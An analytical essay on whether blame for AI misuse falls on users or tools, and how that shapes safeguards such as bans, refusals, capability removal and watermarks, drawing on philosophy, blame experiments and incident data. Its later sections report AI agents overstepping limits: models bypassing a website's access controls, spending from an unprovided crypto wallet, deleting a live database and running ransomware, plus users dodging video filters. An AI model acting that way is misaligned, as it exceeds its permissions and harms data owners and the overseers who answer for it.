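# How blaming the user or blaming the tool shapes the safeguards AI developers build

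## Two ways to assign blame for misuse, and the safeguards each suggests

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to defraud people, harass them or fake images of them. Developers try to limit misuse with safeguards, which are measures that make harm from their products less likely or less severe. Some safeguards act on users, for instance by closing their accounts, and others change the product. Developers choose between the two kinds partly based on where they think the harm comes from.

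In a hypothetical case of fraud, a developer trains a chatbot on a large amount of text, including business letters, and opens it to the public. A man who wants to defraud strangers asks it for a polite notice from a bank about a suspended account, and the chatbot writes one. He adds a link to a page he controls and emails the letter to ten thousand addresses. The email provider's filter stops most of the copies, but one recipient believes the notice and types in her password, and her bank pays out her savings. The actions of the developer, user, email provider, bank and victim were all necessary for her to lose the money in this way, but only the user intended the loss.

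The user-blaming framing holds that harm done with a tool comes from the person who chose to do it, while the tool-blaming framing holds that it comes from what the tool makes possible or easy. If a man uses a chatbot to write scam emails, someone who blames the user will want the developer to ban him and report him to the police, and someone who blames the tool will want a chatbot that does not write such emails. The framing people adopt does tend to change the remedies they prefer. However, deciding who deserves the blame does not settle where a safeguard would prevent the most loss. Almost everyone will blame the man, but it may be easier to change the chatbot or the email filter than to find him.

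### Whether a tool can carry values

The value-neutrality thesis in philosophy is related to the user-blaming framing but stronger. It holds that tools are neither good nor bad and only their uses are. Joseph Pitt (2014) defended it in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, under a slogan that the US gun lobby made famous. Boaz Miller (2021), in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, sets out Pitt's reasoning step by step before attacking it. Pitt argues that if tools held values in any interesting sense, an observer could find those values in the tool, and no observer can. In the blueprint of an overpass, for example, he says the reader can point to a number for the height but not to a value. Pitt grants that engineers weigh cost against safety, but he argues that this gives technology values only in a trivial sense, because people weigh values in every decision.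 He adds that people who blame machines are excusing themselves.

A chatbot looks like a good case for Pitt. None of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is set aside for fraud, and the same parameters will produce a notice for a real bank. But his conclusion is narrower than the slogan. Even if the chatbot is perfectly neutral, its developer can foresee fraud letters and make them harder to get. Miller considers this reply on behalf of those who think technology is neutral, and objects that expected misuse is a weaker reason against building something than evil built into the thing itself, because misuse has to be weighed against the good uses. For a general-purpose chatbot, the good uses should count. It seems one could accept Pitt's whole argument and still support any change to the product that prevents more harm than it causes.

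Langdon Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics*, conceded that "blaming the hardware" looks even more foolish than blaming victims. His best-known example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. On Winner's account, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and so to keep the Black New Yorkers who depended on buses from reaching the beaches. The bridges would have that effect whatever drivers on the road intended. Other scholars dispute the history, and Miller assumes it only for the sake of argument. Even if it is true, it shifts blame from the road's users to another person, Moses, who intended the result, whereas the chatbot's developer presumably did not intend the fraud. Miller gives a closer case, an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, apparently without anyone having planned it. Winner's point still holds in that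 design settles some outcomes before any user makes a choice. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) go further and treat the bridges, along with social media algorithms, as part of what structures a shared world. Their claim is about the conditions of politics in general, and it gives little help to someone choosing between a filter and a ban.

The sociologist Bruno Latour, in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, rejected both slogans about guns. No one thinks that guns kill by themselves, he wrote, and even the National Rifle Association has to admit that a gun adds something to a killing, if only speed. He proposed that a person and a gun together make up a new actor, which bears the responsibility and may have a new goal, as when someone who only wanted to injure now wants to kill. The factual claim about goals probably holds for some people and not for others. Miller carried a rifle for about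 three years of military service and compares it to a heavy broomstick, while Geoffrey Canada, whom Miller quotes, carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx and felt like a superhero. Chatbots may well divide people in the same way. An idle user who gets a convincing letter on the first try might send it without ever having planned to, while a professional fraudster's plans would not change. Because Latour treats every part of the combination as sharing in the act, his account provides no way to decide which part to change.

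Miller's reply to Pitt is more usable because it includes a test. He proposes that a tool embodies a value if some function is value-laden, certain physical features are needed to perform it well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. One of his examples is the bars that divide a city bench into single seats and so stop homeless people from sleeping on it. A chatbot's fluency in business English has many other justifications, so the test does not show that fraud is built into the chatbot. An app built solely for nudification (using AI to turn a photo of a real person into a nude or sexual image without consent) is much more likely to meet the test. Because the test is only a sufficient condition, a product that does not meet it may still embody a value.

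Miller answers the charge of triviality by arguing that values built into objects outlast the people who put them there, as when the bridges kept blocking buses after public opinion had turned against segregation. For AI, the strength of this argument depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can alter a chatbot on its own servers in a day, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. As for excuses, Miller points out that arms makers use neutrality to escape responsibility, just as users might blame the machine. That is fair, but because a claim can be both convenient and true, it doesn't refute the neutrality thesis.

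Everyone in this dispute assumes that a human chose the act. John Danaher, in an essay for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, suggests that the idea that technology is neutral has seemed so plausible because there was always some human to praise or blame, and that it could fail if technology gained agency of its own. If a user told a software agent to raise money and the agent chose to commit fraud, blaming the user would mean blaming someone who did not choose the harm.

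### The same dispute among AI practitioners

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Simon Willison (2024), argued that the creator of a model cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it, any more than the developer of a web browser or a calculator can. He said that if the law made creators liable, only big businesses with legal teams could afford to build general-purpose models. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications instead, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Howard is right that no creator can guarantee a model won't be misused, but few safeguards offer a guarantee, and a partial reduction in harm may be worth having. His remedy also suits hospitals and courts, which regulators can find and inspect, better than it suits the man with the fraud letter.

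Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of AI companies, compared AI safety to "laptop safety" in *The Difference Between "AI Safety" and "Responsible AI"* (2025). He considers the notion of laptop safety obviously flawed because whether a laptop is safe depends on what someone does with it. He still wants to stamp out harmful applications, such as sexual deepfakes, and he accepts that some products are unsafe by construction, such as an aeroplane likely to have a mishap even with a skilled and attentive pilot. By that test, a product is unsafe if it is likely to cause harm even when used carefully. Misuse involves a user who is trying to hurt someone else, and the test doesn't address whether a maker should plan for that user.

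Critics who want to place duties on makers tend to start from how easy the tools are to use. Sage Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, discussed a man who used ChatGPT in planning an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, and people who used the video tool Runway to lay cartoon characters over footage of mass shootings so that it would get past content filters. The information in the first case was already on the internet, and a skilled editor could have made the videos with older software. Lazzaro argues that skill, cost and effort used to keep most people out, whereas users of the new tools need only type a sentence. The strength of this argument depends on how much more harm happens with the tool than would have happened without it, which two anecdotes are not enough to estimate. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told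 Lazzaro that techniques for keeping these systems safe are still "much too limited and brittle", which is a reason both to be cautious before release and to avoid relying on the model alone.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) base their position in *AI safety is not a model property* on the second of those thoughts. They liken the search for a model that no one can misuse to the search for "a computer that can't be used for bad things". They argue that a model lacks the context it needs to recognise misuse. The chatbot in the example receives a request for a bank notice, but not the mailing list or the link that the man will add, which make the notice a fraud. A model that has to judge without these facts will help some criminals and turn away some honest bank clerks. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defence where the attack lands, in email scanners and lists of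 malicious web addresses, which work whether a human or a machine wrote the notice.

Phishing, this kind of email fraud, is about the best example available because the harmful text and the innocent text can be identical. By contrast, no context could make a sexual image of a child acceptable. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* reports the corresponding argument that developers can deal with some harmful outputs most efficiently while building the model, although it finds many criticisms of that approach compelling. Cullen O'Keefe (2024) seems right to reply, in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

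### Harm as the product of a whole system

Road safety had the same dispute decades earlier. According to the Federal Highway Administration, safety advocates used to blame crashes on "the nut behind the wheel", and in 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* blamed the car makers instead. The physician William Haddon (1980), in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy*, shared Nader's anger at the manufacturers, who in his view had stressed drivers' responsibility so that they would not have to build in crash protection. But he asked what would reduce injuries, whatever had caused the crash. Earlier research by Hugh De Haven had shown that most people killed in crashes would have survived in cars designed to protect them on impact. Haddon compared this with polio, where vaccination did more against the disease than keeping children out of swimming pools,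 although it acts later in the chain of causes.

Haddon's best-known tool is a grid. Its rows are the phases before, during and after the damaging event, and its columns are the human, the object that carries the damage, and the environment. For the fraud letter, banks can warn their customers before the event, and the developer can train the chatbot to decline. During it, the email filter can catch the letter and the bank can hold a first payment to an unknown account. Afterwards, the bank can refund the victim and the police can look for the man. Haddon preferred what he called passive measures, which work without continued effort by the public, to active ones, which depend on it. He explicitly extended his list of strategies to weapons. The list also includes childproof caps on poison containers, which Ng's careful pilot would never need.

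The CDC, the US public health agency, cites an estimate that vehicle safety standards based on Haddon's approach saved 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. The approach only partly applies to AI misuse because, unlike in a collision, a person may study the safeguard and look for a way around it.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, drew a similar contrast for medicine. People who take the person approach blame accidents on individuals' carelessness or bad motives, and respond with discipline, retraining and new written rules. Those who take the system approach expect people to err and ask why the defences failed. Reason thought the person approach was popular for poor reasons, namely that blaming individuals is emotionally satisfying and that it suits managers to separate a person's unsafe act from the institution. He compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes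 open, close and move, so that harm gets through only when the holes line up. Some holes come from the people on the spot, while others, which he called latent conditions, come from designers and managers and may go unnoticed for years.

Reason was writing about mistakes. He noted that investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance blameless, which nobody would say of fraud. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* observes that the picture draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". The difference matters because someone acting deliberately can keep trying. Suppose three independent layers each miss one attempt in ten. A single attempt then gets through all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Someone who tries a thousand times, with the same odds each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000,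 or about 63%. If the developer bans him after ten tries, his chance falls to about 1%, unless he reaches the same end with another account, product or method, which researchers call displacement. So even for someone who takes the system view, a measure aimed at the person can make the measures built into the product much more effective.

Developers mostly choose among four safeguards, and each reflects an assumption about where harm comes from. Usage policies with bans fit the user-blaming framing, and capability removal fits the tool-blaming one. Refusals are harder to classify because the developer changes the tool, but the tool keeps the ability and withholds it depending on what a user asks for and appears to want. Watermarks neither restrict the user nor remove the ability. They help only if someone later checks for them and if part of the harm comes from people not knowing that a machine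 made the content. If a fraud victim receives a letter that falsely claims to be from her bank, for example, the harm comes from the false sender, and a watermark would not reveal that because a real bank might also have used a chatbot.

| Safeguard | What the developer does | Assumption about the cause of harm | Framing it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policies and bans | Writes rules on what users may do, and warns or bans those who break them | Certain people choose to do harm, and the developer can deter them or find them and shut them out | User-blaming |
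| Refusals | Trains the model, or adds a filter, to decline certain requests | Harm needs both a bad purpose and a capable model, and the request gives the purpose away | Neither cleanly: the control sits in the tool but responds to the user |
| Capability removal | Changes the training, weights or features so that the system cannot do the thing at all | The ability itself produces the harm, whoever holds it | Tool-blaming |
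| Watermarks | Adds a hidden signal to the output that software can detect | People who meet the output do not know that AI made it | Neither cleanly: the remedy depends on whoever checks the output |

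## Experiments on how people assign blame and choose remedies

Researchers have tested both steps in the claim that blame steers the choice of safeguards. Studies of AI have examined what leads people to blame a user or an AI system for the same harm. Studies of the second step, mostly about road deaths, poverty and street crime, have examined whether describing a harm differently changes the remedy people want.

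### The user, the AI and the developer

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked members of the public in the UK and the US to judge stories about a theft. In the stories, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank, either on a user's orders or by its own choice, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also said how likely the loss would have been without that party. The ratings were independent, so a participant could give every party 100.

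In the first experiment, a user named Henry Brown asks an AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out on its own that it could do so by robbing a bank. The 50 participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and Brown's at 42. In a second experiment, Carro and Lagnado repeated this story with new participants and added two more. In one, Brown maliciously orders the AI to break into the accounts, and participants rated him at 82 and the AI at 62. In the other, the AI chooses both the goal and the method, and the ratings were almost the same as for the original story.

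Only the story with the criminal order describes misuse, and there the public leaned towards the user-blaming framing. They leaned further that way when rating blame, giving Brown 87 and the AI 47. Yet the same participants put the chance of the loss in the low twenties out of 100 whether Brown or the AI was removed. They evidently did not use blame to estimate what removing each party would prevent, and a developer should not read it that way. A developer who did, and divided a safety budget accordingly, would spend almost twice as much on stopping people like Brown as on changing the AI.

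Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles. When an AI gave the criminal order and a man carried it out, participants rated the man at 84 as a cause and the AI at 56, so they saw the human as more of a cause whether he gave the order or obeyed it. When a man chose the hacking himself after a vague request from an AI, they rated him at 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. They did not measure how much control participants thought each party had, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

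A fourth experiment added the developer to the scenario. In the version with the criminal order, the developer had learned in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the harmless goal, the developer had done too little security testing.

| Story | User as cause | AI as cause | Developer as cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the crime | 82 | 62 | not in the story |
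| User orders the crime, developer ignored its test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User gives a harmless goal | 51 | 80 | not in the story |
| User gives a harmless goal, developer tested too little | 38 | 73 | 82 |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowered the ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. With the harmless goal, Brown's causal rating fell from 51 to 38 and his blame from 50 to 36, but both drops were barely statistically significant. With the criminal order, neither rating fell. They also could not show statistically that Brown's ratings dropped by more than the AI's. The stories differed in more than the developer's presence, too. In the later harmless-goal story, Brown goes grocery shopping while the AI runs, and he no longer wants the money for a political campaign.

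When misuse is deliberate, people seem able to hold a developer responsible without excusing the criminal. Participants thought the developer was better able than Brown to foresee the loss (81 versus 71), which is a reason to expect precautions from it. But both developers in these stories had been careless. No participant read about a developer that had tested properly and added safeguards, so the ratings cannot show how much blame a developer avoids by adding them.

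In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a separate tool that carried it out. In the harmless-goal story, Brown's causal rating dropped to 25, half of what it had been, although he had made the same request. This story also left out his political campaign, which may account for some of the drop. Still, an incident report that lists the model, the filter and the payment plug-in separately may well make the user look less important than one that refers only to "the AI".

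### Where blame on the AI goes

People may blame an AI system, but it is not a legal person and cannot pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to that blame when someone else has to take it. The question had become less hypothetical by then because, they note, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations' systems in 2026.

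In one experiment, 199 Americans recruited online acted as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about unintended harm, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the deployer (the company that offered the AI system). Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Jurors faulted the AI in 37% and 40% of judgments on the two stories where the deployer had helped to cause the harm, compared with 10% and 16% on the two where it had not. Some jurors may have faulted the AI as a way of blaming the company. One who faulted the AI kept its share low because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

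Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault, and had them divide the 100% again among the other three parties. They call it blame leakage when the AI's share goes to the user or the victim instead of the deployer. How often this happened depends on where the share should have gone. Three jurors who started with identical answers about the leaked manuscript illustrate this.

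| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's 15 points to the deployer. If a deployer is responsible for its AI as an employer is for its staff, juror A was right and juror B wrongly moved 8 of those points to the victim and the user. But juror B may have only scaled the remaining shares up to 100%. The humans and the company originally held 85% of the fault, so dividing each share by 0.85 turns 10, 40 and 35 into about 12, 47 and 41. Juror C shifted blame even by this standard, because the deployer's share fell and the victim's more than doubled.

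Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had faulted the AI (73%) if the deployer should take everything, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if proportional scaling is the fair benchmark. The second count omits two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, which left nothing to scale. The lower figure is the better evidence that jurors changed their view of who was at fault, but even it may be a little high. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that simply answered twice, so some of the 26 changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

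They connect leakage with what Elish named the "moral crumple zone", the excessive responsibility that people place on the nearest human operator. The operator takes the blame and shields the surrounding system, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash and protects the passengers. The idea fits a user who gives an agent a vague instruction and cannot follow what it does next, but not a fraudster, who chose the harm. However, a usage policy aimed at fraudsters can also catch the first kind of user, for example if it holds users responsible for anything an agent does on their behalf.

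The public does not always accept such an arrangement. In Carro and Lagnado's harmless-goal story, the developer protests that it expects users to supervise the AI continuously, but participants still gave Brown less than half as much blame as the developer. Opinion is also divided when the user is the one at risk. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people examples of manipulative chatbot replies, and participants variously held companies, the model and users responsible.

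### From the cause of a problem to its remedy

*How Citizens Think about National Issues*, a study of attitudes to poverty, racial inequality, crime and terrorism, separates responsibility for causing a problem from responsibility for treating it. Someone can blame a burglar for a burglary and still expect the landlord to fit a better lock. Changing whom people blame may therefore not change the remedy they choose, so researchers have to test whether it does.

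Knowing the remedy can apparently also change how people assign blame. In a final round, Nguyen and colleagues showed jurors how rules on damages would turn their percentages into money. A few jurors then moved a share across a threshold that decided who would pay, and some of them justified the move with new arguments about the facts. This happened in only 10 of 258 judgments.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic news stories, which are about one person or event, from thematic ones, which are about a trend and its background. Springer and Harwood report that in his experiments on crime, poverty and unemployment, thematic stories led people to hold failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy responsible, whereas people who saw stories about particular poor individuals were more inclined to hold the poor responsible. In *Framing Responsibility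 for Political Issues* (1996), Iyengar argued that television relies on episodic stories and so obscures what political leaders did or failed to do.

News about AI misuse is often episodic, covering a single case such as the man who used ChatGPT to help plan an explosion in Las Vegas. According to Iyengar, such a story should direct attention to the man. But Lazzaro used the same story to ask about the duties of AI companies, so the effect is at most a tendency. Iyengar's experiments also concerned whether people blame individuals or society, and a company that makes a product doesn't fit either category.

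Road crashes are a closer comparison because they involve a person, a machine and a designed environment. *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* (Hannigan, 2021) points out that people say a car hit someone but would not say a hammer did. For *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019), Goddard, Ralph and colleagues gave 999 people one of three reports of the same fatal crash. The first focused on the pedestrian and the second on the driver. According to Gizmodo, the third resembled the driver-focused report but added a paragraph about rising pedestrian deaths on a road with fast traffic and few streetlights. Readers of the pedestrian-focused report blamed the pedestrian most and the driver least, while those who read the extra paragraph were far more likely to blame other factors.

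The added context also changed which remedies people supported. Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, in *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims*, report that it raised support for better infrastructure, lower speeds and enforcement, and reduced support for an education campaign. Enforcement acts on drivers, so people who saw a wider pattern still supported controlling individuals. If the same holds for AI, people who see misuse as a pattern might favour both a safer model and more bans, and put less faith in warnings.

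The extra paragraph told readers that the road had few streetlights, which is a good reason to want more of them, so calling this result a bias would be a mistake. Much of what researchers call framing is giving people different facts, and a developer who reads only about individual offenders is missing facts like the one about streetlights.

Wording alone seems to have a smaller effect. The psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky, in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a report that called crime in an invented city either a "beast" or a "virus". Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to want enforcement, and readers of the "virus" version were more likely to want social reform. Hardly any of them noticed. When the researchers asked which parts of the text had influenced them, only 3% pointed to the metaphor, according to National Geographic's *Is crime a virus or a beast?*

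Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments, reported in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, and found no such effect. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and in two of the experiments they also recorded people's preferences before they read the report. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. The researchers acknowledge that their first three experiments were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, so they used more participants in the fourth.

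Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement was due to one of the five answers, neighbourhood watch schemes. People had rated these schemes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined new data with those from the fourth experiment. Under the old classification, "virus" readers chose enforcement more often than "beast" readers. Under the new one, 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers chose it. This result deserves some suspicion because it depends on how a single answer is classified. Their better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which 521 participants chose between street patrols and education reform. In that experiment, 61.0% of "beast" readers and 53.4% of "virus" readers chose patrols.

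So the metaphor probably has some effect, but in that experiment Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points, about three times the difference between the two groups of readers. If "tool" and "agent" work in a similar way, the choice of word might sway a few people who are undecided between a ban and a filter, but it would matter much less than their existing beliefs about personal responsibility.

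### Investigators and developers

Professionals choose most safeguards, and they have more time and information than someone filling in an online survey. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) advises institutions to treat public blame of AI as evidence about what went wrong, even though an AI cannot be responsible. Killoran and Park sort the blame by what people complain about. "I don't know how it works" points to a lack of transparency, and "I couldn't change what it decided" points to a lack of human oversight. Complaints such as "it should never allow that to happen" point to a breach of shared norms, which technical fixes alone will not repair.

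Their article is an opinion piece and does not test whether the matching remedies work. The scheme also suits victims of misuse less well than people who live with an AI's decisions, such as patients whose insurer allegedly used an algorithm to deny them care. A woman who loses her savings to a fraudulent letter may never learn that a chatbot wrote it, in which case an investigator could not learn about the chatbot from her complaint.

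Any such scheme also limits what its users will find. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contained an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. They argue that the causes an investigator identifies reflect the manual's model, and that the organisation then typically sets out to fix those causes. Because they analysed the manuals and did not observe investigators at work, they cannot say how often a good investigator looks beyond the instructions.

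This could happen at an AI developer. Suppose the company's form for misuse reports has spaces only for the account, the request and the rule the user broke. A conscientious reviewer who completes it will have grounds for a ban, but nowhere to record that the model answered a request it should have refused, or that four other accounts got the same answer that week. After a year of such forms, the company's statistics would make misuse look like a problem of bad users.

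The experiments on blame and framing used members of the public, and the manuals were for accident investigators, so neither shows whether AI developers reason this way. Developers know what each safeguard costs and can see how people use their products, which might make them less influenced by how a case is described. They could also lose money when people blame the product, which might make them readier to blame users. Researchers could test this fairly directly by giving safety staff at several companies the same case of misuse, with half reading a version that focuses on the user and half a version that focuses on the product. Each participant would then divide a fixed budget among bans, refusals, capability removal and watermarks.

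## Estimating where the harm comes from before choosing a safeguard

Anyone dividing a budget among bans, refusals, capability removal and watermarks needs to estimate how much harm each would prevent. That depends first on how the harm comes about. In deliberate misuse, the user intends the harm, as the man with the fraud letter did. In careless or vulnerable use, the user means no harm, as when a lawyer files a brief without checking the cases a chatbot cited, or a chatbot encourages someone's delusions. In unrequested action, the AI system does something no user asked for.

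By 16 October 2026, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases of its own agents taking actions nobody had requested, most of them from May or June (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). In one, a model working on a research task got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI had no user to ban in either case. It responded by cutting models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightening its security controls and monitoring more of its own training runs.

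The 19 cases are a poor guide to how often customers run into the problem. The first six that OpenAI published in September all arose during training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. But similar incidents also happen to customers. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026, from the public AI Incident Database, includes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a test version. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gathered 24 cases from public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and believes most occurred in real use.

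A harm can come from both the model and the user. In one incident, lawyers cited cases in court that a chatbot had invented. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth et al., 2025) recorded both a fault in the model and improper use by the lawyers, because the harm needed both. A developer could reduce this harm by making the model more accurate or by getting lawyers to check the cases it cites.

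### Added harm

The figure a developer needs is added harm: the harm that happens with the tool minus the harm that would have happened without it. Researchers also call this marginal risk. For each route, one can estimate it as

number of users × rise in the chance of harm due to the tool × severity

and then add up the three results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 fraudsters use an office assistant. It raises each one's chance of committing a successful fraud this year from 10% to 15%, and a fraud costs the victim $20,000 on average. The added harm from deliberate misuse is 1,000 × 0.05 × $20,000, or $1 million. A million ordinary users each face an extra one-in-10,000 chance of a careless mistake costing $5,000, which adds $500,000. Another 100,000 users let the assistant act as an agent, and each faces an extra one-in-1,000 chance that it destroys something worth $10,000,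 which adds $1 million. The total is $2.5 million, so even a perfect ban on fraudsters would remove only 40% of the added harm.

The same fraudsters would have stolen $2 million without the assistant, so that amount doesn't count as added harm. People also deleted databases by accident before there were agents. Estimating the increase is the hard part, because it requires guessing what would have happened without the tool. Severity is also hard to compare when the harms are of different kinds. It seems better to keep separate totals for money, deaths and abusive images than to invent an exchange rate between them.

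For professional criminals, the rise in harm may come mostly from volume. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers mainly use language models to speed up work they already do, and rarely to carry out novel attacks. If a fraudster who used to send 2,000 letters now sends 10,000 with a chatbot, the chatbot has added 8,000 letters, even if they are no more convincing than before. This conclusion could soon be outdated, since the same review mentions JadePuffer, which in July 2026 became the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that locks up data and demands payment) that a language model carried out entirely by itself.

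FBI figures show how easy it is to confuse harm involving AI with harm that AI added. Americans sent the bureau 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses the bureau recorded for all online crime. The bureau thinks the AI figure may be too low, and many victims presumably can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. But the figure may be too high as an estimate of the harm AI added, because some of these people would have lost their money to an ordinary scam.

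The average complaint mentioning AI involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes scams more damaging. Investment scams take large sums with or without AI, and they accounted for $632 million of the losses in complaints mentioning AI, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

### Counts of reported misuse

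Most other evidence comes from collections of news reports. An early one, *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, covers 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited what the tools ordinarily do, such as imitating a voice, rather than attacking the AI system. Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on AI systems outside research and testing, although they warn that others may have gone unreported. The most common goals were to influence opinion (27%), to make money, for example by mass-producing books (21%), and to commit fraud (18%). A developer who had worked only on stopping people from bypassing its safeguards would have missed most of this misuse.

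Li and colleagues read reports of 499 incidents involving generative AI and recorded what contributed to each. They listed malicious use 198 times, false statements by a model 56 times and improper use, such as a professional's failure to check the output, 23 times. Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system. They also found that the nudification tools identified in reports of sexual deepfakes were based on open-source models. Someone who loses an account with one company can therefore turn to software that no company controls.

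More recent data suggest that deliberate misuse accounts for a growing share of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes 35% of all its incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 incidents in this category, 329 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. A language model classifies the incidents, and the repository advises readers to treat the patterns as indicative. TIME reports an eightfold rise since 2022 in reports of malicious use, though far more people now use these tools. TIME also found that incidents arising from conversations with chatbots increased in 2025.

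*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The last column of the table is a rough assignment of these incidents to the three routes, based on the groups' descriptions.

| Group of incidents | Number | Likely route |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | Deliberate misuse |
| Political influence operations | 25 | Mostly deliberate misuse |
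| Errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 | Mostly careless use |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | Mostly unrequested action |
| Sexual imagery | 12 | Deliberate misuse |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | Mixed |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 | Vulnerable use, with some deliberate misuse |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | Deliberate misuse and unrequested action |
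| Decisions by public bodies | 8 | Mixed |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 | Mixed |

Atherton warns against reading these numbers as frequencies. Fourteen of the 25 influence operations, for example, concern Kosovo, because Atherton searched the Kosovo press for cases that foreign media had missed. The counts also don't measure harm, since a single entry can cover a scam network with 15,500 web domains or one couple whom scammers asked to pay a fake vet's bill for their missing puppy.

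Companies do little to fill the gaps in incident databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with the filings that US-listed companies make to the securities regulator. The companies had reported fewer than 2%. The databases therefore depend on journalists, who are more likely to cover a fake video of a celebrity than an accountant who trusted a wrong total. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that sensational deepfakes are overrepresented and that workers hide their unsanctioned use of AI. So the finding that malicious use outnumbers careless use by almost nine to one probably exaggerates the difference, perhaps by a lot.

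Surveys don't depend on what journalists cover. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a ten-country survey in which 2.2% of respondents said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. That figure leaves out victims who never found out. According to the report, there is also too little systematic data on how common and severe such harms are to assess the overall risk, partly because embarrassment keeps people from reporting them. Researchers have counted abusive images directly for some products, including the chatbot Grok. A developer can do the same with its own logs, which are probably the best source for how many users are involved and how much each one does.

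### How much a safeguard prevents

Once a developer has a rough idea of the harm, it can estimate the share that a safeguard would prevent:

share of harm the safeguard reaches × how well it works there × share not displaced

Banned users who return with a new account count as displaced. The calculation should start from all the harm done with the tool. Added harm already excludes the harm people would have done by other means, so starting from it and then subtracting the harm done by users who switch to other tools would subtract the same harm twice.

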